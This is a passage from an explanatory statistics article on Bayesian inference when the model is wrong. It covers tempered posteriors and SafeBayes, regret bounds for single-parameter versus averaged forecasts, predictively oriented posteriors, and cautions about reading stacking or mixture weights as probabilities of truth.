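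Log loss heavily rewards a forecast for adjusting its variance to the type of observation. A forecast with the same mean as the best candidate, but a variance of 1/80 for easy observations and 1/20 for ordinary ones, gains 0.35 nats over that candidate on each easy observation and an average of 0.15 on each ordinary one. The posterior therefore moved towards complex regressions that were each far worse than the best candidate but had excellent log loss when mixed. Their average estimate of the outcome was poor.

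A mixture can beat every candidate in this way only if the set of candidates is not convex. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The biases 0.2 and 0.8 do not form a convex set, but all the biases from 0.2 to 0.8 do. The set of linear regressions with normal noise is not convex, even if the coefficients can take any value, because a mixture of two normal curves can have two peaks. Making it convex would require allowing arbitrary mixtures of normal curves as noise, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

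Held-out scoring does not always solve the problem. In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that several forms of cross-validation also had severe difficulties with these data.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p(θ | D, η) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior.

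The fair coin with candidates 0.42 and 0.6 shows why tempering can help. The better candidate is 0.42, but on each toss the Bayes factor for 0.6 over 0.42 has an average of

½ × (0.6/0.42) + ½ × (0.4/0.58) = 1.06

Over 100 independent tosses, this compounds to an average of about 310 in favour of the worse candidate. If 0.42 were the true bias, the average would be exactly 1, and strong support for 0.6 would be rare. Raising both likelihoods to the power 0.11 brings the average just below 1, so with equal starting odds, the tempered odds for 0.6 reach 99 to 1 in at most about 1 percent of samples. However, building up the same odds for 0.42 then takes about nine times as many tosses.

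Grünwald and van Ommen show that the regression problem also has a critical power. Below it, the tempered posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior for a different model in which the best candidate is exactly true, so the usual convergence theorems apply. No positive power has this effect for the exact tie between 0.2 and 0.8.

The critical power depends on the unknown true distribution, so the investigator has to estimate a suitable one. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm does this by sequential prediction:

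1. Choose a grid of powers. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Record the expected log loss on the next observation of a single parameter value drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Choose the power with the lowest total loss.

The random draw in step 3 is essential. With equal weights on the candidates 0.2 and 0.8, the averaged forecast loses 0.693 nats on a toss, but a randomly drawn candidate loses 0.916 on average. SafeBayes uses the second loss, so a mixture does not score better when its averaged forecast beats its members. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing the power by the log loss of the averaged forecast, as an ordinary Bayesian would. This tended to select powers near 1, which do not solve the problem.

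In the regression experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error as it did with constant noise. That is about the best one could hope for, since half the observations carry very little information. When the noise assumption was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian updating.

For the coins, stacking is meant to find the mixture that forecasts 0.5, while SafeBayes is meant to find the best single candidate. SafeBayes therefore suits an investigator who wants to interpret the regression coefficients, and stacking suits one who wants only the forecasts.

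Other ways of choosing the power have different aims, so an investigator has to decide what the power is for before choosing a method. Jewson lists methods that match the information in the experiment, some that match the spread of a bootstrap, and some that, as in the drug trial, make credible intervals contain the best-fitting value as often as they should. A related method, the coarsened posterior, assumes only that the model would produce data close to the observed data.

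### The cost of forecasting with a single parameter value

Averaging over parameter values can help even an investigator who aims only to match the best single value. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Duchi, Marsden and Valiant, 2021) compares a forecaster whose every forecast must come from a single parameter value, such as the one that best fits the past data, with a forecaster who may average over many values.

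They measure misspecification by γ, the total variation distance between the true distribution and a member of the model class. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. For a broad range of models and losses, they prove that a forecaster who uses one parameter value at a time can have regret of order √(γn) after n observations, relative to the best value in hindsight. For losses such as log loss, averaging over parameter values keeps the regret to order d × ln n for a model with d parameters, whatever the true distribution is. Ignoring constants, quadrupling the number of observations doubles the first bound but adds only about 1.4 × d to the second.

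The √(γn) result describes the worst case and need not persist as the sample grows. In logistic regression, which forecasts yes-or-no outcomes, the bound eventually returns to a faster rate, but the sample size needed for this grows exponentially with the size of the coefficients and predictors.

Under log loss, the averaging method is ordinary Bayesian forecasting with the full posterior, so this result supports Bayesian averaging. The result extends the ln K bound from a finite list to a continuous range of parameter values, but the benchmark is still the best single value. Duchi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the averaged forecast converges to that value's forecast as data accumulate. They give an example in which the best single value is useless for prediction and a mixture of two values predicts perfectly.

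### Posteriors designed for prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the posterior so that it keeps such a mixture. Their starting point is that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over parameter values that minimises

−Σᵢ ∫ ln p(yᵢ | θ) × Q(θ) dθ + KL(Q, prior)

The first term is the average loss of individual parameter values, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The predictively oriented posterior instead minimises

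−Σᵢ ln ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) × Q(θ) dθ + KL(Q, prior)

The only difference is that this method averages inside the logarithm, so the first term measures the loss of the mixture. For the coin with 55 heads, it gives 0.8 a weight of about 58 percent, almost the same as stacking does. Stacking combines models that the investigator has already fitted, whereas this method spreads weight over the parameter values of one model.

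McLatchie and colleagues prove results for a version that multiplies the first term by roughly 1/√n. If the model is correct, the new forecasts are at most slightly worse than those of an ordinary or tempered posterior. They improve on these only when some mixture of parameter values predicts better than every single value. In that case, they do so in large samples and approach the best mixture's forecasts, and the posterior stays spread out however much data arrives.

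In one application, they predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths. The ordinary posterior's forecast intervals were too narrow, especially at levels above 90 percent. The new posterior's intervals contained the real values at rates much closer to their stated levels, and its log loss was lower.

The method is not coherent in the usual sense, because it has no simple rule for updating the posterior when one more observation arrives. It also requires so much computation that simple implementations are infeasible for models with many parameters. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that works with a much wider range of standard sampling algorithms.

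A gap between the ordinary posterior and the new one can also reveal that a model is wrong. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, using a method for mapping underground rock from the travel times of seismic waves. Comparing the two posteriors by eye revealed when the model had the sensors in the wrong places. The comparison can detect only errors that a mixture would reduce. It would miss the change in the coin that gave 60 heads followed by 40 tails, because a mixture that picks a new bias for each toss does not depend on the order of the tosses either.

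### What the weights do not mean

The parts of a mixture that predicts well may not correspond to real groups or causes. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using only the distance to the hole. The new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But each putt either goes in or misses, so at any given distance the mixture's fit depends only on its average probability of success. A single group of golfers could produce the same result if their probability of success followed a curve other than the logistic one. Testing whether there are two groups would require knowing who took each putt.

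Stacking weights are not probabilities of truth either. Yao and colleagues stacked eight models that predict which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch from a well contaminated with arsenic to a safer one. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves, but 9 percent went to the simplest model, even though it is a special case of the flexible one. It got that weight because the flexible curve wobbled at very short distances to the nearest safe well, and adding some of the simple model reduced the wobble.

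Stacking may not identify a true candidate on the list. Suppose the investigator adds a fair coin to the candidates 0.2 and 0.8, and again sees 55 heads in 100 tosses. Weights of 83 percent on the fair coin and 17 percent on 0.8 give heads a probability of 0.55, as do the original weights of 42 percent on 0.2 and 58 percent on 0.8. Because both sets of weights give the same prediction, stacking does not favour either. But the Bayes factor favours the fair coin over 0.8 by about 4.8 million to 1, and over 0.2 by even more.
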